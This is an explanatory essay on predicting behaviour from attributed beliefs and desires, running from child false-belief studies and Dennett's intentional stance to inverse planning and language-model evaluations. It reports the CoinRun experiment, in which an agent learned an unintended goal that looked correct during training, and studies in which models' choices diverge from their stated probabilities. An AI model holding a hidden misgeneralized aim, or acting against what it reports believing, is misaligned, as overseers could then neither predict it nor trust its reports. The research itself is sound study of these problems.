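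The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the research on children to this debate. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first well-known experiment in 1983. They told children between three and nine a story about a boy, Maxi, who sees his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard and then goes out to play. While he is away, she uses some of it and puts the rest in a green cupboard. Maxi comes back wanting chocolate, and the children were asked to point to where he would look. Each child heard two stories of this kind.

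None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both stories, while 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did. Poor memory did not explain most of the mistakes, since the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the original place in only about a fifth of cases. Children who answered wrongly typically pointed to where the chocolate now was, which is where Maxi would have to look to succeed.

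The experimenters then continued the stories so that Maxi wants either to mislead a rival about the chocolate or to tell a friend the truth. Children who had understood where he would search were also right here about 85% of the time. They expected him to send the rival to the green cupboard, where he believes there is no chocolate, and the friend to the blue one. If he does, the rival gets the chocolate and the friend finds an empty cupboard, so both attempts backfire. A child who simply expected Maxi to succeed would get both answers wrong.

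The three-year-olds' difficulty seems to be in seeing that a person will act on a false thought, not in understanding thoughts in general. A 1986 study by Henry Wellman and David Estes, cited in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, found that children of three are surprisingly good at distinguishing a thought about a dog from a dog. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) note that children give much the same answers whether they are asked where a character will look for an object or where she thinks it is. We would expect this if children who understand the story work out where she will look from what she believes.

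But a child can fail for other reasons. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child has to follow two characters, realise that one of them could not have seen the chocolate being moved, and remember both where it was and where it is now. A three-year-old may fail at one of these and still have some idea of what a false belief is.

A child can also succeed for the wrong reason. With two places, a child who thinks only "Maxi didn't see, so he'll get it wrong" will predict his choice correctly, because there is only one wrong place to look. With three places, this shortcut leaves two wrong places to choose from. According to Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (2021), children do not reliably pass such versions until they are six or seven. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür discuss the awkward finding that some children who pass the false-belief version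 fail control stories in which the character watches the move and so has a true belief. The shortcut might explain this if the children assume someone who can't see into the box will choose wrongly. Or the question may confuse them, because it seems too easy for an adult to be asking it seriously.

These disputes are about when children learn to predict from beliefs, and have little bearing on whether such predictions are correct. Maxi is a character in a story, so the experimenters could not observe where he would look. They scored "the blue cupboard" as correct because adults are confident that he would look there. That confidence is reasonable, since people often go back to where they left something, but the experiment did not test it.

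### When the result is easier to predict

Suppose the keys are in one of four drawers 98% of the time. The agent opens the drawers in random order until it finds the keys or runs out of drawers. An observer who guesses which drawer it will open first is right only a quarter of the time, but if she guesses that it will find the keys, she is right 98% of the time.

The agent could open the drawers in twenty-four orders, each equally likely. The probability of finding the keys is 0.98 for every order, so the formula also gives 0.98. The observer doesn't need to know which order the agent will choose when they all give the same chance of success. The same can be true of failure. McCarthy wanted to be able to say that another person could not convince him that 2 + 2 = 5, whatever that person said. He could be confident of this without knowing which argument the person would try.

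The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about chess in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He could not predict the moves of the former world champion Garry Kasparov, because he would have to play as well as Kasparov to do so. Whether he was guessing Kasparov's next move or a weaker grandmaster's, he would choose the best move he could find. But he could predict that Kasparov would beat the weaker player. Similarly, when a friend drove him to the airport through a city he didn't know, he could not predict each turn, but he could predict that they would arrive at the airport.

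Kasparov's case differs from the four drawers because most legal moves would not lead to a win, so the observer relies on Kasparov's ability to find the ones that would. She also relies on his being much better than his opponent at choosing moves, which makes the result easier to predict than the moves themselves. If two players are equally strong, she may be unable to predict who will win, although she can often predict a single move, for example when a player has only one way out of check.

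These examples compare a very specific attempt, such as opening the third drawer, with a very general result. The observer can predict the attempt too if she describes it more generally. She is almost certain that the agent will search the drawers until it finds the keys, and that both players will try to win. When an agent can get what it wants only by trying for it, success cannot be more probable than the attempt. If there is a 5% chance that the agent never starts searching, the probability that it searches is 0.95, and the probability that it finds the keys falls from 0.98 to 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93.

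This supports the general claim, but a prediction about what an agent will try to do can be uninteresting. Everybody knows that both chess players will try to win, and that does not help anyone decide whom to bet on. Yudkowsky believes that Kasparov will win, and he does not believe this about Kasparov's opponent. For a very capable agent, a prediction about the result is often more informative than one about the attempt.

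An agent with a false belief can still achieve its goal. McCarthy imagined a robot built on Earth to recognise water, then moved to Twin Earth without its knowledge. It would say "This is water" about XYZ, the liquid that behaves like water there, and be wrong. He thought that this need not worry its builders, because the similarity would still let the robot achieve its goals. An observer who expects it to fill a bucket will be right, although the robot is mistaken about what is in the bucket.

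### A Martian, an Earthling and a bottle of wine

Dennett's best-known example of the stance's power is a prediction about a result. The philosopher Robert Nozick had asked him to imagine Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything people do from physics alone. They would know the stock market's closing figure in advance without thinking of anybody as a buyer or seller. Dennett imagined one of them in a predicting contest with an ordinary Earthling.

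In the contest, the Earthling and the Martian both hear Mrs Gardner's side of a telephone call, and both correctly predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Earthling needs only the conversation to predict this, but the Martian has to calculate a huge number of physical events, such as the car slowing down at an intersection five miles away, without which it would have hit another vehicle. He cannot see how the Earthling knew that the person who got out of the car to fetch a bottle would get back in.

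Dennett thought that to someone without the intentional stance, the Earthling's success would look as mysterious as the servant's appointment with Death in Samarra. He thought that fatalists, who believe that what must happen will happen whatever anyone does, were wrong but "almost right". Some patterns in human affairs survive most disturbances, and he thought people describe those patterns when they talk about beliefs and desires.

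The comparison is limited because the driver gets home by wanting to, whereas the servant ends up in Samarra against his wishes and would presumably have met Death there whatever he believed. When another car appears at the intersection, the driver sees it and brakes, and if the first shop has no wine, he can try another. The Earthling can ignore these events because the driver will deal with them. The persistent searcher likewise reaches the same result by whichever route is necessary.

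The Earthling's method works for obstacles that the driver can notice and get round. It doesn't work if he picks up a bottle of grape juice with a wine label, because nothing about the bottle would make him put it back. A prediction that he will bring home real wine therefore depends on a fact that is not in his notional world. Wine could also arrive without the driver doing anything, for example if the boss brings some. In that case the result may be more probable than the attempt, but the prediction no longer depends on the driver's beliefs.

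Most of the results that Dennett thought people predict so well take only ordinary competence to bring about. Suppose the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB. Dennett predicted that the President would meet the rest of the Cabinet, that the Cabinet would support relieving the Secretary of his duties during investigations, and that there would be a news conference, then stories, editorials and letters from readers. Nobody could say who would write the letters, but thousands of people could write one, and people who try to write to a newspaper rarely fail. Predicting that the investigators would discover the truth would be riskier, because the Secretary's old associates might be working to prevent it.

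### The burglar and the walk through Boston

The philosopher Timothy Williamson denied that belief is the best guide even to what people will do. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he imagined a burglar who spends the whole night ransacking a house, at great risk of discovery. Williamson thought it better to explain the burglar's persistence by saying that he knew there was a diamond in the house than by saying that he had a true belief that there was one. The true belief might have rested on a mistake. If somebody had told him that the diamond was under the bed when it was in a drawer, he would have been right to believe that there was a diamond in the house, but he might well have gone home after looking under the bed.

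An example with made-up figures shows how knowledge could help a predictor. Suppose 60% of burglars with this true belief know that the diamond is somewhere in the house, and 90% of those would search all night. The other 40% have only the false tip about the bed, and 20% of those would search all night. An observer who learns only that a burglar has the true belief should put the chance of an all-night search at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If she learns that he knows the diamond is in the house, she should raise her estimate to 0.9.

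But she could get the same improvement by learning more about what he believes. A burglar who expects the diamond to be under the bed has a different notional world from one who thinks it could be anywhere in the house. Magnus and Cohen argued against Williamson that, in the cases he considered, explanations that cite beliefs are no worse than those that cite knowledge. A blog post, *Reply to Holmen on Williamson* (2009), tests the point with a duplicate burglar who is just as convinced that there is a diamond. A wildly improbable quantum event has made his belief false, so he doesn't know there is one, but he searches in the same way as the original. Their results may differ, because only the original has a diamond to find.

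Williamson still has a point about an observer who has to make her prediction as the burglar goes in. She may not know why he believes the diamond is there or how he will react to an empty jewel box. It then helps her to be told that he knows it is there, because knowledge usually rests on good evidence, and he is less likely to give it up at the first disappointment. An observer who could follow his beliefs through the night would not need this information, because she could see whether his conviction weakened and revise her prediction.

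Long actions cause a more general problem for predictions that start from the agent's view, because an agent learns things as it acts, and what it learns depends on the actual world. Stalnaker's objection about Boston applies here. *What's in the head* reports that he thought nobody could fully explain a walk through the city on some business without mentioning the streets.

Predicting a whole walk seems to require knowing the walker's surroundings as well as his state of mind. Suppose a man in Boston sets out for a bookshop, finds the usual street closed, goes round by the river and stops on a bridge because it has started to rain. His state of mind at his front door might determine what he would do if he found a street closed or if it rained, but an observer has to know something about Boston that afternoon to tell which of these plans he will use. The same state of mind would produce a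 different route in a different city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about turning on a tap, which provides water on Earth but not on Twin Earth. Duplicates who do the same things get the same results only if their environments are the same.

The man's own view is enough to predict the next step of his walk. If he believes that the bookshop is round the corner to the left, he will turn left, whether or not it closed last year. An observer can predict the whole route by repeating this at each corner, provided that she keeps adding what he has just seen. She then needs facts about the city itself, both to work out what he sees and to work out what happens when he acts.

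An observer can often find out what the man believes by looking at the city. Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs starts from the truths that an agent's experience has made available, and someone who has lived in Boston for thirty years will have learned a great deal about its streets. She may therefore predict his turns better from a current street map than by questioning him. That map would be a poor guide to the turns of a tourist with an out-of-date one. She should look at the tourist's own map to predict where he will turn, but she also needs the current map to predict where he will end up.

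## How are beliefs and aims worked out from behaviour when the agent may reason badly?

A man is standing under a tree in the rain. Most observers would say that he wants to stay dry and believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett used a case like this in his first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969), to argue that behaviour by itself never reveals a belief. Where the man stands is evidence that he thinks it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and vice versa. An observer could instead say that he wants to get wet and believes rain falls hardest under trees, or that he wants to get wet and knows he should step into the open, but stays put because he reasons badly.

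An interpreter must assume some limit on how badly an agent reasons, because without one she can fit any beliefs and desires to anything the agent does. She must also allow for some bad reasoning, or she will misdescribe everybody who makes mistakes.

### What the agent ought to think, or what you would think

Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, discuss two rules that Dennett distinguished for attributing beliefs and desires. The normative rule is to attribute the beliefs and desires an agent ought to have in its circumstances. The projective rule is to attribute those you suppose you would have in its place. The rules can differ, as in Dennett's example of a mouse faced with a cat and some cheese. An observer in the mouse's place would see both, but she would not be afraid of the cat. To use the projective rule, she has to imagine having a mouse's needs,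 while the normative rule lets her attribute those needs directly.

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2011) argued that people measure one another against themselves, not against an ideal reasoner. He imagined an engineer, Oscar, whose job is to halt any factory operation that might cause an explosion. One day an explosion happens. The data on Oscar's desk logically implied an equation that every competent safety engineer knows is a sign of danger. But showing that the data implied it took a new theorem, which a Cambridge professor did not prove until six months after the accident. Nobody would say that Oscar ought to have seen the danger, or predict that he would. Yet an ideal reasoner believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so an observer who treated Oscar as one would have expected him to stop the operation.

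Otto, a junior employee at the same factory, has to memorise a list of instructions, including one to order an evacuation if the red light flashes. The light flashes and he does nothing. Nobody will believe him if he claims that he knew the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but that ordering an evacuation never occurred to him. Observers will suspect that he was asleep or had a sinister motive. Stich explains that we can easily imagine failing to prove a theorem, but not making Otto's mistake. The projective rule therefore allows for familiar failures of reasoning and makes us suspicious of strange ones.

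The projective rule also has limits. Fodor and Lepore describe a three-year-old who hears an adult talking about the analytic/synthetic distinction, a piece of philosophical jargon. The child may correctly conclude that the adult has beliefs about it that the child cannot understand. But the child cannot work out what they are by asking what would lead him to say such things, because nothing would. Fodor and Lepore thought this example refuted a theory of what it means to say that somebody believes something. For a predictor, it shows only that projection doesn't help when the agent has thoughts the predictor cannot understand.

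Stich thought the normative rule was often just as unhelpful, because in most cases we have no idea what an agent ought to believe. Should Descartes have believed his theory that vortices move the planets? When an insect flies past a frog, should the frog believe that there is an insect to its right, that there is food there, or only that something tasty will arrive if it flicks its tongue? The choice matters less for prediction than for philosophy, since all three beliefs would lead the frog to flick its tongue. But an observer who wants to predict what the frog will do with a plastic insect has to choose one. The normative rule works best on questions with plain answers, such as what seven times five is, where we can apply it even to Martians.

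### The boy at the lemonade stand

Stich mainly objected to Dennett's claim that, when a prediction fails, people question the agent's rationality only as a last resort. His counterexample is a boy who sells him lemonade and gives him two cents too little change. Stich's first thought is that the boy is not yet very good at sums, rather than that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is a cheat.

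He thought that such explanations were very common and that they could not apply to Dennett's idealised agent. An astronaut who sends his craft into a spin may have had to calculate a setting by hand and got it wrong, or he may have seen a nearby asteroid through the window and forgotten to allow for its gravity. People's desires can also differ from those an ideal agent would have. Smith knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he stares at a bar by the checkout for a minute, then buys it and eats it. Brown collects spiders and spends his August holiday in the Nevada desert looking for one more, although he hates hot weather and doesn't think spiders are pretty. Predicting where Brown will go requires knowing that he wants the spider, even though nobody would say he ought to want it.

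Dennett (1981), in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, answered with a fuller version of the lemonade scene. The boy charges twelve cents a glass. A customer gives him a quarter, and he hands back a dime and a penny. When the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to look surprised, blush, apologise and hand over two more cents. We expect surprise because he believed he had given the right change, and a blush because he does not want to cheat anyone or look as though he does. These predictions all treat him as rational. It is much harder to say what he believed when he made the mistake. He might have thought that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that a dime and a penny make 13 cents, or he might have had no definite thought about it. Dennett thought that there may be no right answer, and that explaining the slip requires an account of how the boy does arithmetic, which belongs to the design stance.

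He also denied that a rational agent has to believe everything that follows from its beliefs. He wanted to use "rational" as a general term of approval for ways of thinking, not tied to logic or any other formal theory. This handles Oscar's case, since nobody disapproves of an engineer for not having proved a new theorem. But without a formal theory to consult, an observer has to rely on her own sense of good reasoning to decide what an agent ought to think, so following the normative rule may in practice be much the same as projecting.

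The two philosophers would predict the same blush, but they disagreed about whether predicting the mistake belongs to the intentional stance. Dennett had accepted that people make such predictions, as when a spectator says that a chess player will forget about a threatened knight once his opponent moves her queen. He regarded these as rough generalisations about human weakness, and thought that a rigorous version would belong to the design or physical stance. Whoever is right, an observer can predict the blush from the boy's beliefs and desires, but she needs to know something about how he subtracts to predict that he will hand over eleven cents, as the teacher who marks his homework might.

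Dennett also started from rationality because he thought natural selection should favour animals whose beliefs are mostly true. Stich pointed out that it favours useful beliefs, which can be false. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do well to treat every similar berry as poisonous, even if nearly all of them are safe, because missing a few meals harms it much less than eating poison. An observer who credited this animal with accurate beliefs about berries would expect it to eat them. She could correct her prediction without giving up that assumption by supposing that the animal knows most of the berries are safe but is extremely averse to being ill. Both explanations predict that it will leave the berries alone, so she cannot tell from this behaviour whether its beliefs are false or its desires are unusually strong.

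In 1983, Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett sensibly advised observers not to call people irrational without a well-supported account of what they are doing instead. Knowing that someone is bad at sums is little help in predicting his answer, since there are many wrong answers. It helps much more to know that he drops two cents when he counts out change.

### Coffee, tea and Bayes' rule

Since the 2000s, cognitive scientists have turned this kind of reasoning into mathematics under the name of inverse planning. Planning goes from beliefs and desires to an action. Inverse planning starts from the action and asks which beliefs and desires would have made it sensible. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

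P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is how likely the observer thought each combination of belief and desire was before the agent acted. She multiplies it by the probability that an agent with that combination would act as this one did, then rescales the results to add up to one.

To find the probability of an action, most models assume that the agent usually picks the better option but sometimes doesn't:

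P(action) ∝ exp(β × utility)

Utility measures how well the action would satisfy the agent's desires if its beliefs were true. The number β measures how reliably the agent chooses. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best option. When β is above 0, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Stich had suggested that Dennett might study a range of imperfect agents, each falling short of the ideal in some specified way, and β describes a very simple range of this kind. Dennett had been wary of the idea in 1971. He compared fixing a permitted level of error to adding a rule to chess that allows a certain number of illegal moves. But a model with β only estimates how often errors happen, without treating any of them as acceptable.

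An invented agent wants either coffee or tea, with one drink on its left and the other on its right. The drink it wants has a utility of 1, the other has a utility of 0, and β is 2. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the agent goes towards the side where it thinks the drink it wants is with probability 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. It goes the other way with probability 0.12.

Suppose the observer knows that the agent believes the coffee is on the left, and at first thinks it equally likely to want either drink. The agent goes left. The probability that it wants coffee rises from 0.50 to

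(0.88 × 0.50) / (0.88 × 0.50 + 0.12 × 0.50) = 0.88.

If she doesn't know what it believes, there are four possible pairs of a belief and a desire. She starts by giving each a probability of 0.25, and after the agent goes left they look like this:

| The agent believes | The agent wants | Probability of going left | Probability of the pair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee is on the left | Coffee | 0.88 | 0.44 |
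| Coffee is on the left | Tea | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Tea is on the left | Coffee | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Tea is on the left | Tea | 0.88 | 0.44 |

The probabilities of the two pairs in which the agent wants coffee still add up to 0.50. The observer has learned something, though, because she now thinks it very likely that the agent went to where it believed the drink it wanted was. If she later learns that it believed the coffee was on the left, her estimate of the probability that it wants coffee will rise to 0.88. Seeing it go left a second time, with the same unknown belief, would not help her work out which drink it wants.

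The observer can learn more if the agent finds out that it was wrong. Suppose it goes left, sees tea, and crosses to the coffee on the right. Assume that it doesn't mind the walk and chooses with the same β as before. The probability that it wants coffee is now 0.88, and the probability that it originally believed, wrongly, that the coffee was on the left is 0.79.

### The student and the food trucks

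Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested a model of this kind against human judgement in 2011. They showed people simple animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come there, but there are only two parking places, and a building can hide the farther one from view. In one animation the student walks past the Korean truck until he can see round the building. He sees the Lebanese truck there, turns back and buys lunch from the Korean one.

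Viewers tended to say that he had wanted Mexican food and had expected to find it round the corner. The Mexican truck never appears in the animation, but it belongs to his notional world at the start of the walk. Viewers inferred it from seeing him pass one truck and turn away from another.

The viewers rated how much the student liked each kind of food and what he had believed was parked in the hidden place. The model estimated the same things by calculating how a roughly rational student would plan his walk under each combination of beliefs and desires, given what he could see from every point and the effort of walking. Its ratings of desires correlated with the viewers' at about 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match, and its ratings of beliefs at between 0.7 and 0.8. A rival model in which the student always knew where the trucks were did clearly worse. It could not explain the walk, because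 a student who knew that the Lebanese truck was round the corner, and preferred Korean food, would have had no reason to go and look.

In a larger 2017 study with Julian Jara-Ettinger, the correlations were above 0.9 for both desires and beliefs. The researchers also reversed the task. They told viewers which food the student preferred but hid the carts, and asked them to work out from his path which cart was where. People and the model again gave similar answers. An observer who knows what somebody wants can therefore learn from his behaviour about things that he can see and she cannot.

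These experiments are good evidence that people interpret behaviour in something like this way, but they can't show whether people interpret it correctly, because the student is a cartoon with no real preferences to check the answers against. The researchers also had to specify in advance which trucks, beliefs and desires the model should consider. *AutoToM* (2025), by Zhining Zhang and colleagues, automates this step. A language model reads a description of a situation, suggests which beliefs, desires and observations might matter, and estimates the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. If the answer is too uncertain, the program adds more mental states or looks further back in the story. It outperformed earlier methods on five sets of test questions about what characters think and want. However, the language model may leave out the true explanation, and Bayes' rule can only compare the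 candidates it is given.

Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, had already asked what justifies an observer in attributing thoughts about food, or about anything else, to an animal. He thought Dennett gave too little guidance beyond assuming rationality and not attributing complicated thoughts where simpler ones would do. Bennett proposed looking at the whole range of situations in which the animal behaves in a certain way. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects one chemical, the chemical explains the behaviour and the observer need not mention food. But another animal may dig in one place, climb in another and chase in a third, in response to quite different sights and smells. If all these situations have in common is that the animal can get food by doing something, or thinks it can, the observer needs the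 idea of food to describe the pattern.

The same test can separate two possible aims. Suppose a monkey gives an alarm call and its companions climb a tree. The monkey may have wanted them to climb, or to believe that a leopard was nearby, and one episode cannot show which. The observer should look for cases in which climbing would be the wrong response to a leopard and see whether the monkey still calls. In the drinks example, she would need a situation where wanting coffee and wanting tea lead to different actions whatever the agent believes, such as one where both drinks are in plain view.

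### When every error could be a preference

The drinks example assumes that β is positive, so the agent tends to choose the drink it prefers. If β is −2 instead, the agent still believes the coffee is on the left, but it usually chooses the drink it wants less. Seeing it go left then lowers the probability that it wants coffee to 0.12. A coffee lover with a β of 2 and a tea lover with a β of −2 behave identically, so an observer who thought the two values equally likely could not tell which drink the agent wanted, even after watching a thousand choices and knowing exactly what it believed each time.

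Although nobody takes the perverse tea lover seriously, an observer cannot dismiss him simply as needlessly complicated. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed this in 2018 in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which separates an agent into two parts. One is a reward function, which measures how good each result is by the agent's own standards. The other is a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together, so even if she knew what the agent would do in every possible situation, many different pairs of planner and reward function would fit.

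Some of the pairs of planner and reward are absurd. The agent might be perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what it does in each situation. It might be perfectly irrational and want the opposite. Or it might want nothing and have a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann then asked whether a preference for simple explanations would rule out the absurd pairs of planner and reward function. They measured the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. Anyone who has a pair can compute the agent's behaviour from it, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each absurd pair needs only that program plus a few lines, such as "want whatever this program does", so it is about as simple as any pair can be. The true pair is likely to need a longer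 program, because it also contains information about which parts of the behaviour come from what the agent wants and which come from its mistakes.

This need not contradict McCarthy's comparison with codebreaking, because his codebreaker assumes that there is a sensible message. Armstrong and Mindermann let both the message and the sender's competence vary, which makes it easy to construct a second reading.

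The result matters little to someone who only wants to predict what an agent will do as it is now, because all the competing pairs fit its behaviour equally well. It does matter to someone who wants to help the agent or change it. If Smith buys the chocolate because he is weak-willed, he might thank a friend who steers him to another checkout. If he thinks the taste is worth a week of hives, he will be annoyed. A standard noisy-choice model implies the second explanation. If Smith buys the bar nine times out of ten and β is 2, the model assigns chocolate with hives a value to him about 1.1 units higher than having neither.

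The observer has to assume some things that she cannot learn from the behaviour, such as that regret is a sign of error. The lemonade boy's blush is good evidence that he meant to give the right change if she treats it as a reaction to a mistake and not as one more thing he wanted to do. She might also assume that people are usually right when they say what they want, or that a known human bias is a flaw in reasoning and not a taste. In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built such a bias into a model of inverse planning. Their simulated agents overvalued immediate pleasures, so one might choose a route past a doughnut shop, mean to walk on, and give in when it got close. A model that allowed for this weakness could infer that the agent would have preferred a healthier meal. Random mistakes alone could not explain why the agent gave in so predictably.

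All these assumptions come from what observers know about people. This gives the projective rule a better defence than Stich offered. When an observer treats Smith's purchase as a lapse because she has bought chocolate against her own better judgement, she adds information that his behaviour does not contain. That information is likely to be accurate if he is built like her, but she has much less reason to trust it when she is interpreting an octopus or a computer program.

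### Reading an aim off a purpose

One way to work out an artifact's aims is to ask what its makers built it to do, as Dennett did with the chess computer. He thought that evolution gave animals their purposes in a similar way. Bennett objected that people attributed beliefs and desires to animals for centuries before anyone thought of evolution. He held that what an animal wants depends on how it behaves, or would behave, in various environments, not on how it came to exist.

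An experiment from 2022 shows how knowing a designer's purpose can mislead someone predicting a system's behaviour. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch, Lee Sharkey and colleagues trained a small neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the network only for getting the coin. The coin was at the far right end of every training level, and the network learned to reach it very reliably. Anyone who knew the purpose of the training would have said that the network wanted the coin, and its behaviour was consistent with that.

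The researchers then put the coin in other places. The agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still jumped skilfully over the obstacles, so poor play would not explain this. An observer who assumed the agent was trying to reach the right-hand end would have predicted that it would run past the coin, while one who assumed it had the aim its makers intended would have expected it to stop there.

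During training, the two aims had always led to the same behaviour, so no number of successful runs could have distinguished them. The drinks example posed the same problem with an unknown belief instead of an unknown aim. This overlap in behaviour also explains why the agent became much more likely to go for the coin when the researchers placed it at random in just a few per cent of the training levels.

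Later work suggests that the failure is easier to correct than it first seemed. In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues reported a method that got a CoinRun agent to collect the moved coin without any new reward information. In 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied similar failures in small grid worlds. Training for the best average score can leave a mistaken aim in place if the levels that would expose it are rare, because failing on them hardly lowers the average. The researchers tried methods that concentrate on the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the score it could have had. These methods produced the intended behaviour more often, although not in every case.

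Someone who has only the trained agent can't change how it was trained, but she can move the coin. If the agent runs past the coin, she still won't know whether it is trying to travel right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To find out, she would need a level with the wall on the left.

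## Do attributed beliefs and aims predict what language models do?

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Companies that make chatbots train the model further so that its text reads like the replies of a helpful assistant. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which normally stay fixed while people use the model.

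An instance is one run of the model together with the text it is processing, such as a conversation or a patient's record. Thousands of instances of the same model may run at once, each with different text. A persona is a character with stable traits that the model produces, like the polite and patient assistant most users interact with.

Most users already take the intentional stance towards chatbots. Someone who asks for a recipe without nuts expects the reply to leave out almonds, because a system that knew almonds were nuts and wanted to help would leave them out. But many different accounts of the model's beliefs and aims predict the same recipe, much as two aims fitted the CoinRun agent's behaviour in training. A harder test is to use some of a model's answers to infer what it believes, then predict its other answers from those beliefs.

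### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social-science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

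For each case, the researchers put sixteen questions to each of nine models, which ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Three questions called for an estimate of how likely something was, given as a number, a rating on a five-point scale, or a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen called for a yes-or-no decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease, and the other twelve came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first question might include a rule to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%, the second might describe missing a case as four times as bad as a needless test, and the third might offer a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. Someone who only wants the best average result would say yes to each of the three if the chance of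 disease is at least one in five.

If a model acts as though it had a belief about the patient, its sixteen answers should fit together. Smolin and Wilder represented the degree of belief as a single hidden number, z, between 0 and 1. They assumed that each yes-or-no decision depends on it like this:

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, so it rises with the probability and is 0 at 50%. They required β to be positive, so under the equation the model becomes more likely to say yes as its belief that the patient is ill grows stronger. Together, α and β set the tipping point, the degree of belief at which yes and no are equally likely. A larger β makes the change from no to yes sharper, much like the β of inverse planning.

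For a hypothetical question with a tipping point of 20%, a model with a β of 3 says yes 83% of the time when z is 0.3 and 8% of the time when z is 0.1. With a β of 0.5, it says yes 57% and 40% of the time, respectively, so an observer who knew what the model believed would still be mostly guessing.

The simple form of the equation matters because if answers could depend on z in any way, a single number could encode any behaviour. The attributed belief would then explain no more than the beliefs we could attribute to Dennett's lectern. The researchers tried looser versions, one with a more flexible curve and one with two hidden numbers, but neither predicted noticeably better.

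The researchers estimated α and β for each question from some of the cases and tested predictions on the rest. In each test case, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The capable models' scores ranged from about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. The weaker models' scores were much lower, and some of these may still be too high, because the researchers dropped any case in which a model failed to give sixteen readable answers. Llama 3.1 70B gave all sixteen in only 63% of the Werewolf cases.

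These tests used new patients but familiar kinds of question. The researchers then made prediction harder by leaving out one kind of question, such as bets, when they fitted the equation. To predict the bets, they had to take the tipping point from the odds in the prompt. They also fitted the equation on two domains and predicted decisions in the third, and finally did both at once. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models. An observer who had watched one of these models screen patients and forecast experiments, and who knew some of its other decisions about a suspected werewolf, could predict quite well whether it would bet on him. The weaker models became much harder to predict.

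To predict a capable model's decisions, an observer can ask it one question instead of sixteen. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive value, above chance, of all the other answers combined. It predicted weak models' decisions less well.

These scores measure how well an observer can predict a decision from the model's notional world. They don't depend on whether the patient really has kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether the hidden number is a belief in any deeper sense.

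The prompts also made the models easier for an observer to predict than they usually are. Every prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, and many stated the rule or the payoffs, so a capable model could often estimate a probability and compare it with the threshold. That is a way of acting on a belief, but the researchers had supplied most of the aims. Each test was also a single decision in response to a single prompt. A model that spends an afternoon repairing a program makes hundreds of decisions, many of which depend on the results of earlier ones, and these experiments do not show that one attributed belief would predict them.

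### Sixty per cent likely, but no bet

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues, including Wilder, found that a model's choices can diverge from its stated beliefs. They asked models in one prompt how likely a patient was to have a condition, and in a separate prompt whether to diagnose it, rule it out or make no diagnosis. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems, giving sixteen combinations of model and problem.

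One of their tests was whether a model's stated probability contained all the information about a patient's illness that its choice did. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in forty, and those forty turn out to be ill more often than the rest. The model must have responded to something in their records that its stated probability did not reflect. All sixteen combinations failed this test, though the failures were often small. When a statistical program already had the stated probability, adding the model's choice reduced the program's error in predicting who was ill by about 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

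The researchers also checked whether choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the sixteen combinations. Six more were consistent with either a rise or no change, and only Llama 4 Scout's choices about children with fever violated the pattern. The stated probabilities were therefore an incomplete but still informative guide to what the models would do.

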